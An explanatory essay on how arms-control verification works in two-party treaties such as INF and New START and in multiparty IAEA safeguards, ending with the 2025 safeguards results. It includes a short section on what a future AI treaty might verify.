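# How treaty verification changes as the number of parties grows

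## What verification is and the tools it uses

Verification means gathering evidence on whether states are keeping a treaty and judging that evidence. It matters most in arms control, where a state that cheats in secret could gain an advantage in a war. States have organised verification in two main ways. Two states can watch each other, using their own satellites and sending inspectors to each other's bases. Treaties with many parties (states bound by the treaty) more often rely on an inspectorate, an international body whose staff inspect on behalf of every party. The choice between them depends partly on how much checking the parties think they need, and they often disagree about that.

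### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but couldn't agree on how many times a year inspectors could visit sites inside each country. The Soviet Union would accept two or three of these on-site inspections, and the United States wanted seven. The inspections mattered because, although seismic instruments outside the Soviet Union could pick up an underground explosion there, a small explosion could look like an earthquake, and sometimes only a team on the ground could determine which it was.

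The American number had some scientific basis. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, and Adrian Fisher of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency defended it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that March (*Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, 1963). Two years earlier, the United States had asked for 20 inspections. Its scientists had since found that they had overestimated the yearly number of relevant Soviet earthquakes by a factor of about two and a half, and they now expected around 170 events rather than some 420. Fewer ambiguous events require fewer inspections, and dividing 20 by two and a half gives eight. Fisher was wary of this arithmetic. The old quota of 20 had applied only to the 70 or 80 events above a certain size, whereas the new quota of seven could be used for almost any event the instruments detected.

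The scientific evidence narrowed the range of inspections but did not determine the number. At a White House meeting on 18 February 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the number of suspicious events at about 60 a year and said he thought that six inspections, or eight to ten, gave a high enough probability of ruling out a significant test, according to notes in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). To see roughly what the two sides were arguing over, suppose a state hides five tests among 60 suspicious events and inspectors choose at random which events to visit. Three visits would include at least one of the tests about 23% of the time, seven a little under half the time, and 20 about 88% of the time. Real inspectors would improve their odds by going first to the most suspicious events, but they would sometimes reach the right place and find nothing.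 The odds rise smoothly, with no threshold at seven, so somebody has to decide whether a one-in-two chance of exposure would deter Moscow and how much it would matter if it didn't.

American officials disagreed about the answer. Rusk told the senators that no system could be foolproof, and that it was enough if any undetected test was too small to upset the military balance. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had objected in writing to the government's position. He thought the Soviet Union could run a series of tests undetected and learn something useful from it by planning carefully and spreading the tests over several places.

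Khrushchev wrote that inspection was unnecessary and that he had offered two or three visits only for the sake of an agreement, according to a note appended to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that he regarded anything above three as tantamount to spying. Rusk understood his reasoning. The United States was an open society where secret testing would be very hard to hide, so the Soviet Union had little need of inspectors there and saw the visits as a concession for which it got nothing in return. Confusion over an earlier offer made things worse, because Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had proposed two to four inspections, while the negotiator insisted that he had said eight to ten.

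In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, tried to get round the deadlock over the number of inspections by counting those in the Kurile Islands separately. About 38% of Soviet earthquakes happened there, and the islands held no important military installations. He estimated that three inspections anywhere in the country plus two for the Kuriles alone would deter cheating about as well as five anywhere. Rusk said at the hearing that even a hundred inspections would give no assurance if the rules for choosing sites and staffing teams were bad. But by then the number had become a political issue in its own right. Senator J. William Fulbright, the committee's chairman, complained that wanting more than a certain number made you a patriot and accepting fewer made you soft on communism.

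On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet offer of two or three on-site inspections a year, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could watch for violations from outside the other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, which the National Security Archive says then became routine.

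An earlier American paper, which ICAAD has put online from the Eisenhower Library, insisted that any inspection quota rest on scientific facts and rejected a "purely political decision". A recent War on the Rocks article on AI treaties, by contrast, treats both 1963 numbers as political judgements about how much remaining doubt a government should accept. That seems right about the last step, turning a probability into a demand for a set number of inspections, but it is a little unfair to the seismologists, whose new earthquake count was the official reason for lowering the quota from 20.

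Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, say that verification aims at "sufficient confidence" in compliance, not certainty. A system should have an acceptable probability of detecting a significant violation, and each state decides for itself what "acceptable" and "significant" mean before bargaining over them with the others. These judgments also depend on how many weapons the treaty allows. Hiding an extra 10 percent gains a state less under a limit of 4,000 warheads than under a limit of 100, and once the limit is zero, one or two hidden warheads could matter strategically. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre, adds that detection has to come early enough for the other parties to respond. The handbook also describes the problem that the 1963 negotiators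 faced. States that distrust each other want the most checking, but they are also the most anxious about what inspectors will see.

### The tools

Most verification systems begin with a declaration, a state's own account of what it holds and where. The first declaration sets a baseline and later ones report changes. Parties may also have to give notice of certain events, such as a large military exercise, so that nobody mistakes them for something more threatening.

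A state's declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. Suppose a state declares ten sites but has eleven, and inspectors visit all ten and find everything as declared. The declaration is correct, because everything in it is true, but it is incomplete, and more visits to the same ten sites would not reveal the omission. To find the eleventh, inspectors need some way to look beyond the declared sites. Verifiers learned this from Iraq, whose secret nuclear programme came to light in 1991 although inspectors had been checking its declared facilities.

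National technical means, or NTM, are the satellites, sensors and signals intelligence that a state uses to watch another state without entering it or needing its permission. *Technology and politics*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, points out that the US-Soviet treaties of the 1970s relied on NTM but never defined the term. The United States feared that a list would reveal sensitive systems and leave any systems it omitted unprotected. According to the American negotiators, the Soviet Union did not want to legitimise US listening posts in third countries. The parties promised not to interfere with each other's NTM or deliberately hide things from them, but without an agreed definition they later quarrelled over how far the Soviet Union could encrypt the radio data from its missile tests. NTM work best on large objects, so they are much better at counting missile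 silos than warheads, which are small and can be kept in storage.

Inspections on the ground fill some of that gap. A routine inspection follows a schedule that the host knows in advance, so the host has time to prepare for it and also to hide evidence of a violation. A short-notice inspection leaves less time to hide evidence, and it implies no accusation. UNIDIR and VERTIC say that real inspections are rarely "anytime, anywhere", a common phrase in this field. The treaty usually limits where inspectors may go, how long they may stay and what equipment they may bring. Many treaties also set an inspection quota, which is the number of visits that a party may make or must accept in a given period. Some allow managed access, under which the host may shield secrets unrelated to the treaty, for instance by covering a machine or switching off a computer.

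Occasional visits are not enough at a few sites, which need continuous monitoring. People or instruments stay at these sites permanently. The United States and the Soviet Union used continuous monitoring at the gates of each other's missile factories to check what came out.

A challenge inspection is one that a party requests because it suspects a violation, often at an undeclared site. It is the most direct way for inspectors to reach such a site, and the most contentious, because the request amounts to an accusation. In treaties with many members, the request usually has to pass through a treaty body, whose voting rule matters a great deal. Under a "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless the body votes to stop it. Under a "green light" rule, it goes ahead only if the body votes in favour, so a suspected state and its allies can try to delay the vote. Some treaties make a party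 pay for a frivolous request. UNIDIR and VERTIC found in 2003 that parties had seldom used challenge inspections and had not abused them.

Instruments can do part of an inspector's work. Seismic stations detect explosions from thousands of kilometres away. On site, cameras record activity in storage rooms, tags identify individual items, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. Machines monitor continuously, and their designers can limit what they record. One US-Soviet treaty let inspectors X-ray missile canisters at a resolution high enough to identify the missile but too low to reveal its design. This was a simple information barrier, a device or procedure that gives inspectors the answer without the sensitive data behind it. But inspectors need proof that nobody has tampered with the machines. Sensors also raise false alarms, and someone still has to read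 the data.

Verification eventually produces disputes, and treaties normally provide a forum for them. Two-party treaties set up a joint commission where officials can raise doubts in private, while larger treaties use an international organisation. Mayhew and colleagues argue that the US-Russian treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 partly because neither government made full use of their joint commission. They advise governments to raise complaints there early and quietly, because positions tend to harden once an accusation is public. However, a commission cannot force a settlement, and a government that has decided to leave a treaty has little reason to use one.

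None of these tools works well alone. A satellite photograph of a new building proves very little until someone checks the declaration and finds that the building is not listed. Even then, inspectors may need to visit to learn what is inside.

### Who inspects

Treaties have assigned the job of inspection in three ways. In the simplest, the parties send their own officials to inspect each other. The American proposal of 1963 moved toward this arrangement. Earlier drafts had provided for international teams, but the new version put the United States and Britain in charge of selecting suspicious events in the Soviet Union and leading the teams sent there. Rusk called this more rigorous and more economical. The Soviet government had also disliked the international version. It objected to a worldwide detection system under a single administrator and wanted a board of three, because it did not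 want its defence programme to depend on the will of a third party.

Parties can also create a new body to verify compliance. The convention banning chemical weapons set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has an organisation that runs a worldwide network of sensors, although the treaty has not yet entered into force.

The parties can instead give the task to an existing body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates from 1957 and only later began checking that states without nuclear weapons keep their promise, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to acquire them. Using an existing body saves the parties from building a new one, but the body may fit the treaty less well. Mayhew and colleagues note that the newer bodies can deal with every aspect of their treaties, whereas many questions about the Non-Proliferation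 Treaty lie outside the IAEA's authority and have to wait for the parties' review meetings.

These arrangements overlap in practice. A state with good satellites keeps using them after it joins a treaty with an inspectorate, and it may share what it sees with the inspectors. States without such means gain the most from an inspectorate. But according to UNIDIR and VERTIC, even the United States benefits, because it would have to spend far more to match the test-ban network's sensors.

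### What an AI agreement might check

Governments have no comparable treaty on advanced AI, but proposals for one include several things to check. The most tangible are the specialised chips used to train and run AI models (the chips and the calculations done on them are both called compute) and the data centres that house them. A treaty could also cover training runs, the long computations that produce a model. War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical case in which the United States and China must declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation, and the chips themselves might supply attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of what they have run. Other things to check are evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, and model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model and that anyone who copies them can use. Weights are easier to hide than a large data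 centre, because they fit on a few disks while the data centre draws a lot of power.

### Comparing the arrangements

Two-party and multiparty treaties can be compared on four measures. Burden is the money and staff that verification requires, plus the disruption to inspected sites. Intrusiveness is how much a party has to reveal, including information unrelated to the treaty. Trust in inspectors is how confident the parties, both inspecting and inspected, are that inspectors will report honestly and keep anything else they learn confidential. Detection is the chance of catching a significant violation in time to act on it.

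Any such comparison has to account for differences in what the treaties cover. Most two-party treaties concern weapons, while the largest inspectorate, the IAEA, checks mainly civil industry. The secrets at risk in a civil nuclear plant are mostly commercial, such as process designs, while those at a missile base are military. If IAEA inspectors can enter more places than American inspectors could in Russia, the difference may have little to do with the number of parties.

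## Two parties checking each other

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. For more than two decades afterward, they limited only the nuclear weapons that each could count from outside the other's territory. They then agreed to far more extensive inspections. By the 1990s American inspectors lived beside a Russian missile factory, and officers from each side looked inside the noses of the other's deployed missiles.

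### From satellites to resident inspectors

The first limits on long-range nuclear weapons came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, which the parties later cut to one. An interim agreement, usually called SALT I, capped the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither agreement provided for inspections, so the parties relied entirely on national technical means (NTM).

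Each side could check the other by satellite because the limits applied to silos and other large objects. Kifleyesus-Matschie (2006), in *The role of Verification in International Relations*, explains how the SALT agreements used launchers to count missiles. Each side assumed that a silo held as many missiles as it could, and added that number to the other's total. If a permitted weapon looked like a limited one, its owner had to make it visibly different in a way connected with its function. The counting assumption could be wrong about a particular silo, but both sides could apply it using satellites, and an error would overstate a force rather than hide part of it.

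The Soviet Union was slow to supply its own figures. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* recounts that when the Soviet delegation finally handed over official numbers for bombers and launchers during the SALT II talks, its leader told his American counterpart that they had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history". The two sides signed SALT II in 1979, but the United States never ratified it.

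On-site inspection began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The US and Soviet leaders signed it in December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988.

The inspections came about partly because American officials had often asked for them expecting Moscow to refuse. It was never clear how the officials would react if Moscow agreed. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would want Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops. The Reagan administration nevertheless demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and Mikhail Gorbachev surprised it by accepting the principle. The treaty let inspectors visit only declared and former missile sites, and the search for secret ones still had to be done by satellite.

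INF inspectors began by checking the numbers that each side had declared. They then watched crews destroy the missiles and confirmed that the emptied bases had closed. For thirteen years, each side's inspectors could also return at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. According to Kifleyesus-Matschie's figures, the United States made all 185 of the short-notice visits it was allowed, while the Soviet Union and its successors made 141. Counting every type of visit except permanent monitoring, the United States made 540 and the Soviet Union and its successors made 311.

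Each side could also station inspectors permanently at one of the other's factories. The Americans chose Votkinsk, in Russia, and the Soviets chose Magna, in Utah. The Votkinsk plant assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty permitted but that closely resembled the banned SS-20. The inspectors measured vehicles leaving the plant and could look inside any big enough to carry a banned missile. Policymakers in both countries insisted on permanent inspectors, though some arms control experts thought them unnecessary once the two sides had agreed to ban the whole class of missile, because a single sighting anywhere would then prove a violation.

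The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, applied these methods to long-range weapons, which mattered more to both sides. By the time it entered into force in 1994, four successor states had taken the Soviet Union's place. Its inspection protocol ran to 74 pages and covered twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition, including visits to count the warheads on a missile. Inspectors could also ask to visit suspect sites, but the host could refuse except at three named facilities in each country.

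New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, simplified verification by cutting short-notice inspections from 28 a year to 18 and ending the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk. Russia instead had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory.

| Treaty | In force | Inspections | Permanent monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | None | None |
| SALT I | 1972–1977 | None | None |
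| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Short-notice quota of 20 a year, falling to 10; all inspections ended in 2001 | One factory on each side |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 28 short-notice visits a year, plus other inspections and exhibitions | Factories assembling mobile missiles |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 18 visits a year | None |

Critics saw the changes as a retreat. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* judged that only two of START I's main verification provisions had survived relatively intact, one of them the reliance on national technical means (NTM). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argued that the lower quota was misleading because ten of the 18 visits each did the work of two older ones, so 18 visits would yield as much as 28 did before. Russia also had far fewer sites left to inspect. This is a good answer to the concern about fewer visits, but it doesn't address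 the change at Votkinsk, where advance notice from Russia replaced monitoring at the factory gate.

New START was more intrusive than START I in one important respect. START I counted each missile as carrying an agreed number of warheads, while under New START the parties declared how many were actually there and inspectors could check. Anderson and McDonald (2017), in *Deter and Downsize*, attribute the change to about 30 years of practice, during which both militaries learned how to receive inspectors without giving away too much. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds a similar pattern across nuclear arms control, where the strongest verification systems all followed weaker ones. Experience probably made each step after 1988 easier, but it can't explain the largest step, from no inspections to several hundred, which depended on a new leader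 in Moscow.

### Helping the other side's satellites

Satellites remained the main source of evidence even after inspections began. In the 1970s the parties promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, but they could still disagree about what was deliberate. A roof over a missile, for example, might be there only to protect it from the weather. Later treaties therefore specified what the parties had to show.

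Because the SS-25 resembled the SS-20, the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to periodically open the sliding roofs of its SS-25 shelters so that American satellites could see which missile was inside. START I confined mobile missiles to areas of limited size and capped the number in each. A satellite could then count the missiles in one area without searching the whole country, and an extra missile, once confirmed, was evidence of a violation.

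START I also settled much of the old dispute over encrypted radio data from missile tests. It banned encryption on nearly all flights of long-range missiles and required each side to hand over its recordings. New START reduced this to an annual exchange covering up to five launches on each side.

The parties also told each other about movements that a satellite might pick up. According to an analysis of START I's notification rules posted by the Federation of American Scientists, these messages were meant to help the other side understand what its NTM had detected. If a launcher disappears from a base, it could be hidden or on its way to a repair shop. If a notification says it is going for repair, the other side can look for it there.

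So national technical means were less independent than the name suggests. The United States owned the satellites, but how much it could learn from them depended partly on what Russia did with its roofs, what messages it sent and where it parked its missiles.

### One inspection under New START

Under New START, each side could make ten Type One inspections a year, at bases with missiles or bombers ready for use, and eight Type Two inspections, at places that held only weapons or launchers not in service. According to the inspection annex as NTI reproduces it, each side had to list the types of aircraft that would carry its inspectors within five days of the treaty's entry into force. The other side then had ten days to object.

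When American inspectors wanted to visit a Russian missile base, the United States gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten was coming, but did not say which base it would visit. The team leader named the base only after the team had landed at an agreed airport. From then on, Russia had to restrict the movement of missiles and launchers at the base, so that nobody could drive one away while the inspectors were travelling.

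At the base, Russian officers told the team how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile. Its crew opened the front section, where covers hid the design of the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. They could also check a missile's serial number against the shared database. At a bomber base, the team would look into bomb bays and count the nuclear weapons there. The two sides then signed a written report, and they could take any disagreement to a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

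Inspectors opened only one missile per visit, but repeated visits raised the chance of catching a violation. Suppose Russia had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors opened one missile at random on each of ten visits a year. They would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in the first year, and 88% over two years. The true odds would have been somewhat lower, since some of the ten visits went to bomber bases. Even so, a government planning to cheat for a decade would have had to expect to be caught, and it could not tell in advance which missile the inspectors would choose. The State Department counted 328 inspections by the two sides over the life of the treaty.

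### Only what the protocol allows

An inspector at a missile base could do only what the treaty text permitted, a principle Mayhew and colleagues sum up as "everything not explicitly allowed is banned". They contrast it with treaties that let inspectors do anything the text does not forbid. INF inspectors, for example, could bring measuring tools, scales, radiation detectors and cameras, but the host could examine them all at the point of entry. Inspectors needed permission to take a photograph, and each photograph had to be made in two copies, signed by the team leader and the escort.

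Such strictness is needed because information that shows compliance can also help an enemy aim. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower could fly over the other and photograph its military bases. SIPRI notes that the plan might have reduced fears of surprise attack. It would also have given American bomber commanders reliable information about Soviet targets, which they badly lacked. Moscow refused mainly for that reason.

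A closed list of permitted actions limits this danger. It also makes the job of the officer in charge of the base easier, because he can refuse any request that isn't on the list. If inspectors could do anything not expressly forbidden, he would have to justify each refusal, and refusing might look like evidence of guilt. The protocols grew so long partly because inspectors could not make any check that the drafters had left out.

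Both sides had also learned from the SALT agreements to choose their words carefully. Kifleyesus-Matschie argues that satellites detected every significant violation of those agreements, and that the trouble came from vague definitions and the lack of agreed figures. A precise, closed list of what inspectors may do suits a treaty that limits known weapons at known bases, but it works poorly for finding a secret site, where nobody can say beforehand what an inspector will need to do.

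### What two parties supply, and the suspension

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred inspectors from its bases. The United States found Russia in breach of the treaty in January 2023, and in late February President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet*, the announcement only confirmed existing Russian policy. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. These events severely test the advantages usually claimed for two-party verification.

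One advantage is that both parties accept the same obligations. Under the INF Treaty the two sides had equal rights, but the Americans made more visits because the Soviet side had more missiles to destroy and more places to inspect. American teams went to 130 sites in the former Soviet Union, while the other side's teams had only 31 to visit. Still, neither side could demand access that it would not grant, which kept the demands reasonable. In 2022 reciprocity also gave Moscow a respectable argument for closing its bases to inspectors. It claimed that Western flight and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors at home, so inspections would run in one direction only. Washington denied this.

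Each side can also retaliate against obstruction. The INF Treaty set no limit on the number of escorts, so a host could have surrounded an inspection team with officers and made its work miserable. But as Kifleyesus-Matschie points out, the host would have to expect the same treatment on its next visit. The threat of retaliation works as long as both sides want to keep inspecting. In June 2023 the United States retaliated against Russia by revoking its inspectors' visas, but Russia had already given up its inspections, so it lost very little that it still wanted. Reciprocity seems much better at discouraging petty obstruction than at discouraging a party from ending inspections altogether.

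Problems are easier to settle with a single counterpart. The SALT agreements set up a Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private at least twice a year. Between 1973 and 1978 it worked out how to dismantle weapons and resolved several disputes about compliance, with no other governments to persuade. Its privacy later became a weakness. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, called it a carpet under which Soviet violations had been swept, and the Reagan administration largely stopped using it. A two-party arrangement can stop working whenever either party loses interest. After 2022 New START had no other members who could press Russia to return and no permanent staff to carry on part of the work, though an international body might not have fared better against a state as powerful as Russia.

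The suspension had the least effect on the evidence each party collected for itself. American satellites could still watch silos, submarines and bomber bases without Russia's cooperation, and Russia said it would keep respecting the treaty's numerical limits. But satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, so they could not check the treaty's best-known limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The suspension therefore removed the evidence that was hardest to replace, which was evidence about warhead numbers. The treaty's expiry also ended its ban on concealment and the duty to send notifications, which had helped analysts interpret satellite images.

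### The states outside

In the 1980s SIPRI recorded the anger of neutral and developing countries at a system in which two governments owned both the weapons and the means of checking them. Some countries hosted American or Soviet listening posts but had no right to see what the posts collected. The treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed gives every party the right to observe suspicious activity there, but at the time only the two superpowers had the equipment to do it.

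Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors visited American missile bases in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany. These countries agreed to admit the inspectors under a separate accord with Washington, but they had no part in negotiating the treaty and no inspection rights under it.

At the workshop that Mayhew and colleagues describe, representatives of states that have given up nuclear weapons raised a more basic complaint. Their states renounced these weapons partly in return for commitments by the nuclear powers, including one to pursue disarmament. If only the nuclear powers check each other, everyone else has to take their compliance on trust. The United States and Russia might each be satisfied that the other had destroyed its missiles, while Brazil and Indonesia had no evidence of their own. The two nuclear powers could also agree to overlook each other's violations,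 although their rivalry makes this less likely.

Supporters of two-party arrangements argue that they are easier to manage, more reciprocal and less exposed to the political complications of adding participants. Inspectors from states without nuclear weapons might also learn how to build them. These are good reasons for two nuclear powers to prefer inspecting each other, but they leave outsiders without evidence that either is complying. From 2007 to 2015, Britain and Norway worked on procedures that would let a state without nuclear weapons help verify the dismantling of a warhead without learning how it was made.

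## One inspectorate for many states

Brazil and Indonesia had no evidence of their own that the United States and Russia were complying with New START. They have more evidence about whether Japan is building a bomb, because the IAEA inspects Japan's nuclear plants and publishes its conclusions every year. The agency's checks, known as safeguards, are meant to detect diversion, the removal of nuclear material from peaceful use to make weapons. In 2025 safeguards covered 190 states.

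### Eight kilograms in a month

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside reactor fuel, or uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors can't account for every gram, so the IAEA sets its goals by the significant quantity, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites the values in the agency's glossary: 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) containing 25 kg of that isotope. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so a bomb could contain less. Critics have long called them too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

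The agency also has to notice a loss in time for governments to act. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, which draws on the same glossary, explains that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The agency assumes that the state has already built the secret workshops, practised on substitute materials and finished the rest of the weapon.

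Suppose a country has a store of plutonium oxide powder, already separated from spent reactor fuel, and a pond of spent fuel at a power reactor. Two spent fuel assemblies from a common type of reactor hold roughly 8 kg of plutonium, so either place could supply a bomb. The powder could become bomb components in one to three weeks, but the spent fuel would take one to three months because it is so radioactive that workers would have to cut it up and dissolve it by remote control. The IAEA's standard goal is to detect a diversion within one month at the store and three months at the pond, so inspectors need to check the store about twelve times a year and the pond about four. Fresh low-enriched fuel, which a state would have to enrich further, needs checking only once a year.

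The goals are a compromise. A state that had made all those preparations could finish the components in three weeks, before the next monthly check. Governments also don't always let the agency meet the goal. The one-month limit applies to highly enriched uranium too, and the IAEA (2026) reports that it reminded Iran in July 2025 that a check of its declared stock was already overdue.

### From the declaration to the Board

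The country with the plutonium store begins by sending the IAEA a report on all its nuclear material and the designs of the plants that handle it. It must also set up a national office to keep the accounts and deal with the inspectors. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), some states had still not established a proper accounting system, and some national offices lacked independence from the companies whose plants they oversaw. Such weaknesses take up extra agency time and money.

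Accounting for nuclear material resembles a shop's stocktaking. The agency and the state divide each plant into areas, and the operator records everything that enters or leaves each area. From time to time, usually once a year, the operator measures what is actually there. The gap between the books and the stock is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals) − (departures + closing stock)

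The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material should be zero at a reactor, where the fuel comes in solid, countable assemblies. It is almost never zero at a plant that handles powders or liquids, because measurements contain errors and some material sticks to the pipes. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its records could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody has taken any. Accounting alone can't meet the detection goal there, so the agency also has to watch how material moves through the plant.

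Inspectors then test whether the books are accurate. Suppose the store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Somebody who emptied four cans would have 8 kg. If inspectors pick cans at random, they have to test 87 for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four, or 32 for a 50% chance. A more careful thief would take 40 grams from every can, which also adds up to 8 kg but leaves no can obviously empty. Inspectors can look for both kinds of theft by checking many cans quickly with a radiation detector and sending small samples from a few to a laboratory for precise analysis.

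This kind of calculation also lay behind the 1963 argument over three or seven inspections. But once the IAEA has chosen the chance of detection it wants, its staff can set the sample size themselves, without having to agree on the number of cans with each government.

Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If a seal is intact and the camera shows nobody opening the store, inspectors can rely on last month's measurements instead of repeating them. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. It allows many of the twelve yearly checks at the store to be fairly short, with a full stocktaking once a year. But a gap in the record can be hard to repair. After Iran removed cameras and other equipment in June 2022, the agency could no longer say how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) the country had made.

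During a visit, inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count and measure material, examine the seals and collect the camera recordings. They may also check that the plant still matches its declared design, since a new pipe could be used to remove material. Inspectors make some visits with little or no notice.

Analysts in Vienna compare the results with everything else the agency knows about the state, including satellite images, trade data, published research and information from other governments. They look for inconsistencies, such as a purchase of equipment for which the state has declared no use. The agency asks the state to explain any discrepancy and may send inspectors back.

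The staff then draw a conclusion about each state and report it to the Board of Governors. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026) says the Board has 35 member countries and meets five times a year. The Board can find that a state has broken its agreement and refer the matter to the UN Security Council, by vote if its members disagree. In 2011 it voted to call on Syria to remedy its non-compliance, after the agency judged that a building destroyed four years earlier had very probably been an undeclared reactor.

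### Why safeguards centred on declared material

The steps above work well for material that a state has declared. Their rules come from the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which states without nuclear weapons must conclude under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its standard text, the IAEA's 1972 document INFCIRC/153, gives the agency the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The IAEA interprets this as requiring it to check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. But the agreement gave inspectors few ways to check completeness, since on routine visits they could go only to agreed points in declared plants.

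The drafters had commercial reasons for this. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries were building nuclear industries, and they feared that inspectors would hold up production or leak their methods to competitors, while American, British and Soviet plants would face no compulsory inspections. Many experts also assumed that a state wanting a bomb would find it easier to take material from a civil plant than to build secret plants. After 1991, Iraq's secret programme showed that this assumption could be badly wrong.

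The drafters also used a formula to limit the agency's inspection effort. Routine inspections of a reactor may take up to 50 person-days a year. At plants that handle plutonium, the ceiling in person-days is normally 30 times the square root of the amount of material in kilograms, so a plant with 400 kg could receive up to 600 person-days and one with 1,600 kg up to 1,200. Two parties can negotiate an inspection quota that suits them both, as Washington and Moscow did. With dozens of states and very different industries, a formula spared the agency from negotiating with each government over every plant.

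The agency can ask for a special inspection outside the places it routinely inspects, but such a request implies suspicion, and the agency has rarely made one. The Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997, gave inspectors a more ordinary way to look beyond the declared material. A state that accepts it must also tell the agency about uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. It must describe every building on a nuclear site, including those it says contain nothing nuclear.

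Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site for another visit. They can wipe surfaces with cloths and send them to laboratories, which can detect microscopic particles of uranium and measure their enrichment. This right, known as complementary access, has limits. At most places away from a nuclear site, inspectors need a question or inconsistency to resolve, and the host may insist on managed access.

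The protocol also changes what the IAEA can conclude. If a state has both agreements and a full evaluation raises no concerns, the agency can reach its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. Without a protocol, the agency draws a conclusion only about declared material. This narrower conclusion can sound more reassuring than it is. For 2023, the agency concluded that Syria's declared material had remained in peaceful activities, although it still thought that Syria had very probably built a reactor without declaring it.

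### The results for 2025

El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's statement for 2025, groups the 190 states by the conclusions the agency reached. The table gives these figures. The three states in the row for specified items come from the list the agency published for 2023.

| Type of agreement | States | What the IAEA concluded for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
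| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 63 | Declared material did; the evaluation of possible undeclared material was unfinished |
| Comprehensive, without Additional Protocol | 32 | Declared material did |
| Comprehensive, Iran | 1 | Declared material did at plants unaffected by the attacks of June 2025; no conclusion on material the agency could not verify at attacked plants |
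| Comprehensive, with an old exemption for small quantities | 11 | No conclusion |
| Specified items only (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The items covered remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offers by the five recognised nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material at selected plants did, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

The agency gave its fullest assurance to 75 states, well under half the total. That doesn't mean it suspected the others, many of which have little or no nuclear industry. Its work on 63 of them was still going on.

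The row for small quantities shows how slowly common rules can change. From 1974 the agency let states with almost no nuclear material suspend most safeguards procedures, to spare both sides pointless work. Under the original text, these states did not have to send an initial report, and the agency could not inspect them. In 2005 the Board decided that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text, but each state had to accept the change separately. At the end of 2023 the old text still applied to 21 states, including Saudi Arabia, and the agency warned that it would stop drawing conclusions about them. Two years later the old text applied to 11. The Additional Protocol has also spread state by state, and 44 states with comprehensive agreements still did not have one in force at the end of 2025.

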